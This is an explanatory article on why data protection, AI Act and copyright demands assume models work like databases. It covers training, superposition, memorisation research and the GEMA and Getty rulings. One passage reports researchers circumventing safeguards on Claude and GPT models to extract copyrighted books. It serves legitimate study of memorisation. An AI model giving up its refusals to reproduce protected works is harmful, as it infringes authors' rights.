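# Legal demands that assume neural networks work like databases or pipelines

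## What do these laws ask for, and how does a neural network hold what it learned?

Data protection law and newer laws on artificial intelligence give people the right to ask an organisation to delete their data, correct errors in it, say where it came from or give reasons for a decision based on it. Conventional software can usually meet such demands because it keeps data as separate entries and processes them by written rules. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, stores what it learned as a very large set of numbers, and legal terms like "record" and "source" have no obvious counterpart among them.

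Suppose Maria Keller asks a shop to delete what it holds about her. The shop's customer database has one row per customer. An employee looks up her name and erases her row, along with the orders that carry her customer number. When the employee searches again and finds nothing, the shop has evidence that it complied.

She then sends the same sentence to a company that runs a language model, a neural network that continues text. Several web pages in the training data mentioned her, and the model correctly gives her employer and home town when a user asks. No row holds that answer, because the model's file contains only billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Searching the file for "Keller" returns nothing, whether or not the model can answer questions about her. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that deleting information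 from a model "is not like deleting data from a database".

### The database picture and the pipeline picture

The shop's case fits the database picture, in which information is stored in records, each record has an address, and changing one record doesn't change the others. Demands for reasons rest on a pipeline picture, in which a result comes from a series of written steps that someone can inspect. A bank's older lending software, for example, might check income, then existing debts, and reject an application at the debt check. The log shows where the application failed, and a programmer can confirm it by reading the rule.

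Both pictures appear in European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 17, the "Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')", the controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies. Article 16, reprinted in the Romanian data protection authority's *Rights of the data subjects*, adds a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Article 15 gives a right of access. According to the DPO Centre's *Article 15*, the controller must provide "any available information as to their source" when the data came from someone other than the person concerned, and "meaningful information about the logic involved" for automated decisions.

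The EU's 2024 AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", under Article 53(1)(d), as quoted in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Enforcement of that duty began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by certain high-risk systems can obtain an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Under the Commission's interpretation in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark outputs in a machine-readable form.

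| Demand | Provision | Who must answer | Picture it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | GDPR, Article 17 | Controller | Database: find the record and erase it |
| Correction | GDPR, Article 16 | Controller | Database: overwrite one field |
| Source naming | GDPR, Article 15(1)(g) | Controller | Database: each record carries a note of its origin |
| Training-data list | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Provider of the general-purpose model | Database: an inventory of what went in |
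| Explanation | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, the organisation using the system | Pipeline: trace the result back through the steps |
| Output marking | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider of the generative system | Pipeline: a last step stamps whatever passes through |

These laws are often worded more loosely than the database or pipeline picture behind them would suggest. Article 15 requires only *available* information about sources, and Article 86 requires the main elements of a decision, which need not mean a trace of every calculation. For training-data lists, the database picture is right, at least in principle, because a training dataset consists of files that a developer can search, count and remove. The difficulty begins when training turns those files into weights. As Bogen and colleagues point out, one can treat a training dataset like a database, but not a model.

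### What training does to a document

A language model works on tokens, the short strings of letters into which software cuts text. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the examples of "girlfriend", which is split into "girl" and "friend", and "measurement", which stays whole. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. The weights start as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless.

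Say that one web page contains the sentence "Maria Keller works in Graz", and that "Graz" counts as a single token. The training software feeds in "Maria Keller works in" and the model gives "Graz" a probability of 0.001. The software measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 6.9. A probability of 1 would have made the error zero. For each weight, the software then calculates how the error would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount. This quantity is the slope of the error, or gradient, and the software uses it to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

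new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

Afterwards "Graz" might have a probability of 0.0011. In practice the software averages the slopes over many passages before each step, and repeats this across the whole dataset.

Keller's page has therefore nudged practically all the weights by minute amounts, and so has every other page, including pages about other Marias, other people in Graz, and Austrian tax law. A weight's final value is its random starting value plus the sum of all these nudges. Subtracting the nudges that came from Keller's page would not produce the model that training without her page would have produced, because the slopes at each step depend on the weights at that moment, and every later step started from weights that her page had already shifted. Developers also don't normally keep the nudges, since for a model with 8 billion weights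 each step is a list of 8 billion numbers. Methods known as machine unlearning approximate the subtraction, but the reliable way to get a model that her page never influenced is to train a new one without it.

The result is usually called a distributed representation, in which each piece of information is spread over many weights, each of which also helps store many others.

### Many features in few dimensions

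Research on the inside of networks gives a more specific account of how this sharing might work. It concerns activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes for each input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one position in a layer of activations, and most neurons do not stand for just one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that reacts to city names in one text, date formats in another, and computer code in a third.

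Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave an influential explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks to compress five features (properties an input may or may not have) into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two opposing pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. The directions overlapped, so each feature also registered weakly as its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together and the network could filter out most of the interference. Elhage and colleagues called this superposition. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right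 angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work has partly answered that question. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) pointed out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of a few thousand dimensions at most. They found strong superposition in four families of open models, with overlaps that matched their predictions. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls superposition a hypothesis and warns that neurons with several meanings do not by themselves prove it.

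If the hypothesis is broadly right, deletion would be difficult even if the network had an index. An engineer could find the direction that represents Keller, but it would overlap with the directions for unrelated things, and the weights that write to it would also write to those.

### How local is a fact?

Some evidence, however, does make a neural network sound like a database. About two thirds of the weights in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, sit in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that one can read such a layer as a set of paired entries. Each "key" responds to a pattern in the text so far, and its "value" makes certain next tokens more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave human experts the passages that triggered each key most strongly. The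 experts recognised at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases that end in a range of times. A 2025 paper reports in its title that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, which are separate networks that researchers now train to pick features out of activations.

So the weights have structure that people can partly read, but the entries work in combination. In the study by Geva and colleagues, a typical input switched on hundreds of the 4,096 entries in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next token differed from that of every individual entry. Each key also had an average of 3.6 patterns, unlike a database with one record per address.

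Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested individual facts with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for the smallest set of layers that still produced the right answer. The average was about six layers in one 8-billion-weight model and eight in another, counting the input layer. For about 80% of the facts, they found a second, deeper route to the same answer. They call the common view that facts sit in specific layers "simplistic and misleading", but leave open whether a model uses the second route when nobody interferes with the first.

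Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, come closest to locating a single fact in a network. They found small groups of components whose removal breaks one fact in one question format and largely spares everything else. In their test on the official languages of countries, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the targeted fact by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, fell by at most 8%. This kind of locality is awkward for a lawyer because it is specific to the question format. The weights behind "What is the capital of France?" differ from those behind a multiple-choice question about the same capital, so an engineer who disables the fact in one format may leave it working in another.

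A model's failure to answer questions about a fact is also poor evidence that the fact has been erased. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (July 2026) describes models that learned new facts in sequence until they could no longer answer questions about the earlier ones. Where training had simply repeated a statement, the weights still retained about 69% of the original increase in the statement's probability.

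*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to break a model's weights into simpler parts. The researchers split the weights into many such parts, of which only a small fraction matters for any one input, and used the result to rewrite by hand how the model predicts words for emotions. The model had 67 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as a modest current model, and the mechanisms they traced in detail concern things like closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". They did not look for a fact such as one private person's home town, though the method may eventually be able to find one. For now, researchers can sometimes locate what a fact depends on, but they need a separate experiment for each fact and each way of asking about it.

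### How much fits

A model can memorise only a limited amount of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits of information, which gave each 64-token string 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits were needed to describe the strings with the trained model's help, and counted that saving as memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

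Apply that to the 8-billion-weight model in Meta's Llama 3 family, which trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.
- Training text: 15 trillion tokens × about 4 bytes = 60 terabytes.

*The Life of a Token* (2026) gives four bytes per token as a rule of thumb, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) supports it with a figure of 3.94 characters per token for English. At four bytes per token, the text is nearly 17,000 times larger than the model's capacity, which leaves one bit for every 520 tokens, or roughly 390 words.

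These numbers are rough. Morris and colleagues made the random-string measurements on models of at most 20 million weights, so applying them to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation. Other work gives lower figures, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per weight. Text also compresses well, so 60 terabytes overstates the space the training text needs. Morris and colleagues put the 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes on disk. That is still nearly 2,000 times what the weights can hold, so on any reasonable estimates the model cannot be a compressed archive of everything it trained on.

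A network can still hold particular texts in full. Dante's *Divine Comedy* is about 125,000 tokens, or half a megabyte, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 7,000 works of that length if the weights held nothing else. Training does not divide this capacity evenly. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements in which models stored 2 bits per weight when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. A poem that thousands of websites reprint is far more likely to be stored in the weights than a page that appeared once. When Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from real text and made the dataset large enough, their models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Commercial datasets are not deduplicated that thoroughly. When a model retains particular training content closely enough to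 reproduce it, this is called memorisation, and researchers have measured it for whole books and song lyrics.

The averages therefore don't show what a model retained about Maria Keller. It may have kept nothing usable from a few mentions on obscure pages, but it may have retained a much-copied news story about her nearly word for word.

### The model and the system around it

A company that offers a chatbot runs a system that combines a model, which is a set of weights, with ordinary software. The system also stores logs of past conversations and notes about each user's account. It often has a retrieval component, which looks up documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model to use in its answer. It may also have an output filter, which blocks or changes certain answers without changing the weights.

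Most parts of the system work much like a database, and only the current weights are hard to remove information from. The company can erase Keller's conversations from its logs and remove pages about her from the collection that the retrieval component searches. It can also remove her from the training dataset, so that the next model isn't trained on those pages, and add her name to a filter.

The filter can be mistaken for deletion, because its effect looks much the same from outside. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes data out of the material that shaped the weights, from suppression, which stops content from appearing in outputs, and neither guarantees the other. They argue that a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him, since models generalise beyond what they saw. A filter on Keller's name leaves in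 place whatever the weights hold about her, and anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. It is unclear which of the two the GDPR requires. Machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data, but Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as "still very much up for debate".

As the table's third column shows, only one of the six provisions, the one on training-data summaries, applies to the maker of a model as such. The others apply to whoever controls the data, provides the system or uses it to make decisions about people. That may be a bank or an employer that rents access to someone else's model over the internet. Such a firm cannot change the model's weights, but it can change what it feeds the model, what it logs and which outputs it lets through.

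## Does a trained model contain copies of the works it was trained on?

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. If a model's weights count as a copy of a book, a company makes a new copy whenever it installs the model on another server, and anyone who passes the weights on is distributing the book, wherever the training took place. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that courts could even order the model destroyed, as they have done with bootleg DVDs. They report that authors in the American lawsuits describe language models as giant copy machines, while technology companies insist that the weights hold only statistical correlations. They tested 200 books and found that each description fits some of them.

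### Measuring what a model has memorised

The usual test takes 100 tokens of text from the training data and cuts them in half. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This gives a yes or a no, but chatbots normally choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce the passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured a probability:

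p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The model computes all fifty token probabilities in one pass over the passage, so nobody has to prompt it thousands of times. Their product, p, is small even when each probability is high. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which means one exact reproduction in roughly 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts. That threshold requires an average of about 87% per token, which models almost never reach on text they have not memorised.

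The researchers checked this with books that the models could not have memorised. One was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published in 2025, after the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 models ended. Excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the likeliest of about 62,000 passages had roughly a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being reproduced. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce only a few famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned these from other websites and documents, so a memorised passage doesn't always come from the book in which a researcher finds it.

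To measure a whole book, the researchers moved this 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated the share of the book's text that fell within at least one passage whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated on file-sharing networks and was used by several developers for training. The researchers chose 100 of the 200 books at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

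| Model | Book | Share of book at p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
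| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. The larger Llama model can reproduce passages covering over 43% of *Harry Potter*, each word for word at least half the time. It retained almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Size alone does not explain how much a model retains, because the much smaller Pythia model retained slightly more of Kadrey's novel than Llama 3.1 did by the same measure.

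For most of the 200 books, the two Llama models in the table could reproduce less than 2% of the text even at the 0.1% threshold, although many books exceeded 10%. Across random passages from Books3, the rate for the larger Llama model was only about 0.6%, yet that model had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Defendants often cite such averages to argue that memorisation is a rare bug, but they are of little use to a court because copyright claims concern particular works.

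These figures describe separate pieces of a book, each prompted with the real text before it. The researchers also tested whether a model could produce a whole book in one go, using *Harry Potter*. Given the first few words of the opening chapter, the larger Llama model generated a nearly perfect copy of the book. The researchers had turned off the random choice of tokens, so the result did not depend on luck.

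The method probably undercounts memorised text. Longer prompts extracted more of it, though the gains levelled off, and even 800 tokens of the preceding text failed to extract some passages of Coates's book.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a model put safeguards around it and train it to refuse some requests. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They counted only long, unbroken stretches of nearly identical text. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models, while Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request.

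The results for *Harry Potter* are far from typical. The researchers tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude produced nearly the full text of two of those books and of two older books in the public domain. The researchers used different settings for each system and warn against using the figures to rank the systems. Newer models have replaced all four systems and may behave differently.

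GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score is little guide to how much of the book its weights retain. Such a safeguard suppresses text in the output without removing it from the weights. The same evidence can therefore matter differently in a lawsuit, because a court may care whether an ordinary user would ever see the text or only whether the weights hold it. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two American cases decided by then, the judges found that training can be fair use, with limitations. Fair use is an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Both judges remarked that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

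### Three rulings on weights

European courts have ruled more directly on whether a model's weights contain copies. The Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) has twice found that a model contained copies, in cases that the German collecting society GEMA brought on behalf of songwriters and publishers. The High Court in London reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator.

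| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2025 | 31 July 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Six compositions, one of them only its chorus | Pictures from Getty's collection |
| Did the claimant argue that the weights hold copies? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal basis for the claim about the model | German right of reproduction | German right of reproduction | UK rules on importing and dealing in infringing copies |
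| Finding on the model | It contains copies | It contains copies | It is not an infringing copy |

### Lyrics in ChatGPT

The nine lyrics in the OpenAI case included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the full judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), all nine were in the training data of the two models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the text of a song by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. Some of the lawyers used customised versions of the chatbot with instructions describing it as an expert on lyrics. The chatbot did not search the web, so it could not have retrieved the answers. It returned altered versions of the lyrics.

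The court inferred from these answers what the weights contained. It compared the outputs with the originals and, according to PwC's *LG München*, ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. Under German law, fixing a work in physical form so that people can perceive it, directly or with a device, counts as reproducing it. The court considered this test met because a simple question made the lyrics appear. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, it was enough that the model contained the texts in reproducible form.

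The court did not require GEMA to identify a separate set of data for each song. It held that a work broken up into parameters is still fixed if those parameters are in the model. It also held that storing the lyrics only as probability values made no difference, since the EU's copyright directive covers reproduction by any means and in any form. Under this reasoning, a copy does not need its own location, as it would have in a database.

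OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right. According to the judgment's headnotes, the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling a training dataset, but not copies that arise in the model during training, because those do more than prepare the analysis. The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. A user who provokes an infringing answer may become responsible instead, but simple questions don't count as provocation.

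### Melodies in a music generator

Suno's software creates songs from a written description, and users can add lyrics for it to sing. In GEMA's second case, LG München I (2026) considered "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no instructions on melody, harmony or rhythm.

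They entered 338 prompts, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos", always using the same prompt for a given song. Suno's generator makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA could choose its six exhibits from up to 676 recordings. Suno called this a targeted search. The court answered that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the result, because the weights, the input and therefore the probabilities stay the same.

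That is correct, but it doesn't show how often a user would hear the original melody, and neither does the number of prompts. GEMA said its other attempts also produced infringing songs and that it had picked the clearest example each time.

A stronger objection is that GEMA gave Suno's generator every word of each song, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for "Männer" supplies only a title, and the rest of the text has to come from somewhere else. Suno argued that the number of syllables and their stresses dictate the rhythm and the outline of the melody, so a similar tune need not have come from the weights. GEMA replied that lyrics affect only which syllables carry the stress. An engineer could test this with a control like the one Cooper and colleagues ran with new novels, by entering the lyrics and style of a song released after training. If the generator repeatedly produced that song's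 actual melody, the result would support Suno's argument. If it never did, the melodies in GEMA's exhibits must have come largely from training.

The judges compared the songs by playing them all in court and consulting sheet music. They refused to appoint an expert because the legal standard is the average listener, and they considered themselves average listeners. They found the verse melody in the "Forever Young" exhibit almost identical to the original, with one minor extra note, although the beat was twice as fast and the closing trumpet solo was missing. They also heard the "Rasputin" exhibit as a simplified version of the original, although it moved to a different key for the chorus and lacked most of the original's instrumental parts.

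This standard is much looser than an exact match of 50 tokens. Copyright protects the recognisable original elements of a work, so an altered melody can infringe. But a recognisable variation is weaker evidence of a copy in the weights than a long identical passage, because similar songs share chord progressions and rhythms that a model could have learned from thousands of other recordings. Suno made roughly this argument when it attributed the similarities to learned statistical patterns. General patterns are an unlikely explanation for the near-identical verse in "Forever Young". The evidence is weaker for "Rasputin", where the exhibit's chorus melody only partly matches the original.

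### Would the songs fit?

Suno also argued that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data, and that nobody could explain why the model would have kept these six songs in particular.

The capacity argument is probably sound for the dataset as a whole, for the same reason that a language model cannot be an archive of its training text. But Suno trained on millions of complete recordings, and 1% of two million recordings is 20,000, so a model could store far less than 1% of them and still hold six songs. GEMA's claim also concerned compositions, which take up far less space than recordings. At ten bits for the pitch and length of each note, a 300-note melody fits into less than 400 bytes, while a compressed recording of the same song takes several million.

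GEMA chose the songs. A collecting society looking for evidence would naturally test famous hits, and models tend to memorise text that appears often in their training data.

### Can numbers without an address be a copy?

Suno's most fundamental objection was that nobody can point to a song in the weights. It argued that an ordinary person cannot read the parameters and that no "parameter player" exists to play them. It also argued that EU law requires the work to be in a form that can be identified precisely and objectively, whatever the context of use, and that a result obtained by a chance path through the model cannot meet this requirement.

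The court held that a copy need not have its own address in storage, and it compared the model's weights with JPEG and MP3 files. A JPEG file stores rounded numbers for how strongly certain wave patterns occur in small blocks of the picture, rather than the colour of each pixel, and software turns those numbers back into an approximate image. A JPEG of a photograph is still a copy of it, so a file can be a copy of a work even if it stores the work as numbers, loses some of its detail and needs software to display it.

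The comparison with a JPEG file is imperfect. The numbers in a JPEG encode one picture, which any viewer will show practically the same way each time, whereas a weight in Suno's model helps to produce every song. A recognisable "Atemlos" appears only for certain prompts, and perhaps only on some attempts. These differences make memorised songs hard to find and delete, but they don't show that the songs are absent.

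Before either Munich ruling, Cooper and Grimmelmann argued for treating memorised works as copies in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), an article on American law. They reason that if a model can reproduce a long and distinctive text that the prompt did not contain, the information must be encoded in its parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be" (quoted in Cooper and colleagues). On this view, a memorised text may be a copy even if there is no practical way to extract it. Ahmed and colleagues cite Dornis (2025), which discusses how memorised works may also meet the definition of a copy under EU law.

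The randomness that Suno emphasised comes from a step after the model has calculated its probabilities. The same weights and input always give the same probabilities, and other software then picks a token at random from among the likely ones. A developer can set that software to always take the likeliest token, which is how Cooper and colleagues obtained *Harry Potter* from Llama. Their experiment comes close to the "parameter player" that Suno said did not exist, at least for one book in one language model, since a few words of input and ordinary software were enough to reproduce the text.

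Output is therefore convincing evidence of storage when a model closely reproduces a long text after a short prompt. The evidence becomes weaker as the output departs from the original or as the prompt supplies more of the work. Neither Munich case required a decision on whether output shows storage when the prompt already contains half of it.

A further difficulty, which Cooper and Grimmelmann call inescapable, is that a model produces a certain text from a certain type of prompt only with some probability, which might be 35% or 1%. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% as the threshold for scientific evidence of memorisation. They suggest that the law may need a different threshold, because the practical risk is limited if someone needs thousands of prompts to get a passage once. The risk may not be so limited, though, because their later work indicates that passages near the 0.1% threshold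 often come out almost word for word on a single attempt once the random choice of tokens is switched off.

The Munich court asked whether simple prompts make the model reproduce the work, and so avoided setting a numerical threshold. This test suits cases where a claimant has obtained such outputs, but it gives a developer little help in checking a model in advance. It also makes the existence of a copy depend on how easily the work can be retrieved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the work is fixed in the weights all along.

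Suno told the court that it had introduced a filter against copyrighted lyrics. GEMA replied that Suno added the filter only after the lawsuit, and that it affected outputs but left the memorised songs in the model. The court's order lists reproduction in the model and infringement in the outputs as separate violations, each of which can carry a fine of up to €250,000. Even a perfect output filter would therefore not satisfy the part of the order about the model's weights.

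### Getty's narrower claim

Getty Images dropped its claim about training during its case against Stability AI, so the High Court never ruled on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, as the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains. The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else has made. Users in the UK could download Stable Diffusion's weights, and Getty argued that this amounted to importing such a copy.

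UK law counts an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion in the UK would have involved unlawful copying, so the model was an infringing copy under this definition even if it contained no copies of Getty's works. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Getty did not argue that the model was or included a copy of any of its works.

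Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so downloadable weights may qualify, but she rejected the rest of the argument. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes her description of the dispute as one about an article that "never contains or stores those copies". She held that exposing weights to infringing copies during training does not make the model an infringing copy. The legal news site Mondaq reports that she distinguished the weights from a memory chip in an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, because the chip had briefly held the copied data and the weights never had.

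### Do the rulings conflict?

The three holdings from London and Munich are compatible, though they can look like a disagreement about how neural networks work. In London, the court held that a model that stored no copies was not an infringing copy. In Munich, the court held that the OpenAI and Suno models did store copies and therefore infringed.

Much of the difference comes from what the claimants set out to prove. GEMA presented outputs that matched particular songs and asked the court to infer what the weights contained. Getty's theory made the contents of the weights irrelevant, so the judge had no reason to examine whether Stable Diffusion had memorised any individual photograph. Her finding therefore doesn't cover a language model that can recite *1984*. If anything, *Sony v Ball* would help a British author with evidence like Cooper and colleagues', because under that ruling even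 a fleeting copy inside a device can count.

Even allowing for the different pleadings, the Munich and English courts may disagree about what counts as storing a work. The Munich court regards a work as stored if the weights make it reproducible. An English court might require something closer to a file. The Getty judgment, which emphasizes whether a model "contains or stores" a work, could support either reading.

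The rulings differ more clearly on training abroad. The University of London commentary concludes that UK copyright law does not apply to training done outside the UK. The Munich court took jurisdiction over Suno's training in the United States under a German rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before one court. It then applied American law and decided that the training was not fair use, as SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports. It applied German law to the copies inside the model because the model also ran on servers in Germany. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies. So a developer that trains entirely abroad can still infringe in Germany by running the model there.

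### The appeals

None of these three rulings comes from a country's highest court. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described it as still pending in August. JUVE Patent, a legal news service, reported that the Suno judgment was not yet enforceable, but the judgment allows GEMA to enforce the main prohibitions provisionally if it first provides security of €150,000 for each.

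In London, Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 on what CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes as a pure question of law. The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* set out the claim for that hearing. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", and Popple and Acton (2026) list the storage of copies among the matters it will not decide. Getty could therefore win without proof that Stable Diffusion contains any pictures, because its argument is about how the model was made.

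The OpenAI appeal is the more direct test of whether memorised text in weights is a copy. The EU's highest court may also influence the answer through *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case about Gemini. The Munich judges referred to that case in the OpenAI ruling, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

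## Does a model hold personal data, and can its errors about people be corrected?

The GDPR gives people rights over personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Suppose a chatbot names the wrong employer for Maria Keller and she asks the company to correct it. Her request applies to the model's weights only if they hold personal data about her. If they don't, the company must still deal with its logs and its chatbot's answers, but it doesn't have to change the weights. The Munich court took reproduced lyrics as proof that a model contained them. Data protection authorities have not agreed that an answer about a person proves that the model contains data about that person.

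### Do the weights hold personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that software splits a name into tokens and training records only how tokens relate to one another across the whole dataset, so neither a token nor a weight relates to an individual. The paper contrasts tokens and weights with IP addresses, which the EU's highest court has treated as personal data because they can lead to a particular internet user. The authority also does not accept personal details in an output as proof of storage, since a model can assemble a true statement from likely words.

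On this view, people cannot exercise their rights against the model itself, and a company may use a model even if someone else trained it unlawfully. The company is still responsible for personal data in its chatbot's inputs and outputs.

The argument from tokens would also imply that a text file holds no personal data. A text file stores each letter as a number, and none of those numbers relates to a person, but the file still contains Keller's address if the numbers are in the right order. Whether a model contains the address depends on whether its weights preserve enough of that order to reproduce it. They do for *Harry Potter*, and they may for a widely copied news story that names people. The thesis is more convincing for people whom the training data mentions only once or twice. It is probably right about most people in a training dataset and wrong about some.

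The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took up the question at Ireland's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a general answer in either direction. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so authorities must examine each model. They may treat a model as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

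- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a model's weights, and how likely it is that someone could obtain it through queries. Both assessments count all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An output filter can reduce the second likelihood but not the first. A model that only a firm's employees can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download. The EDPB also expects documentation, including the ratio of training data to parameters and the results of simulated attacks, although passing these tests proves resistance only to the attacks tried.

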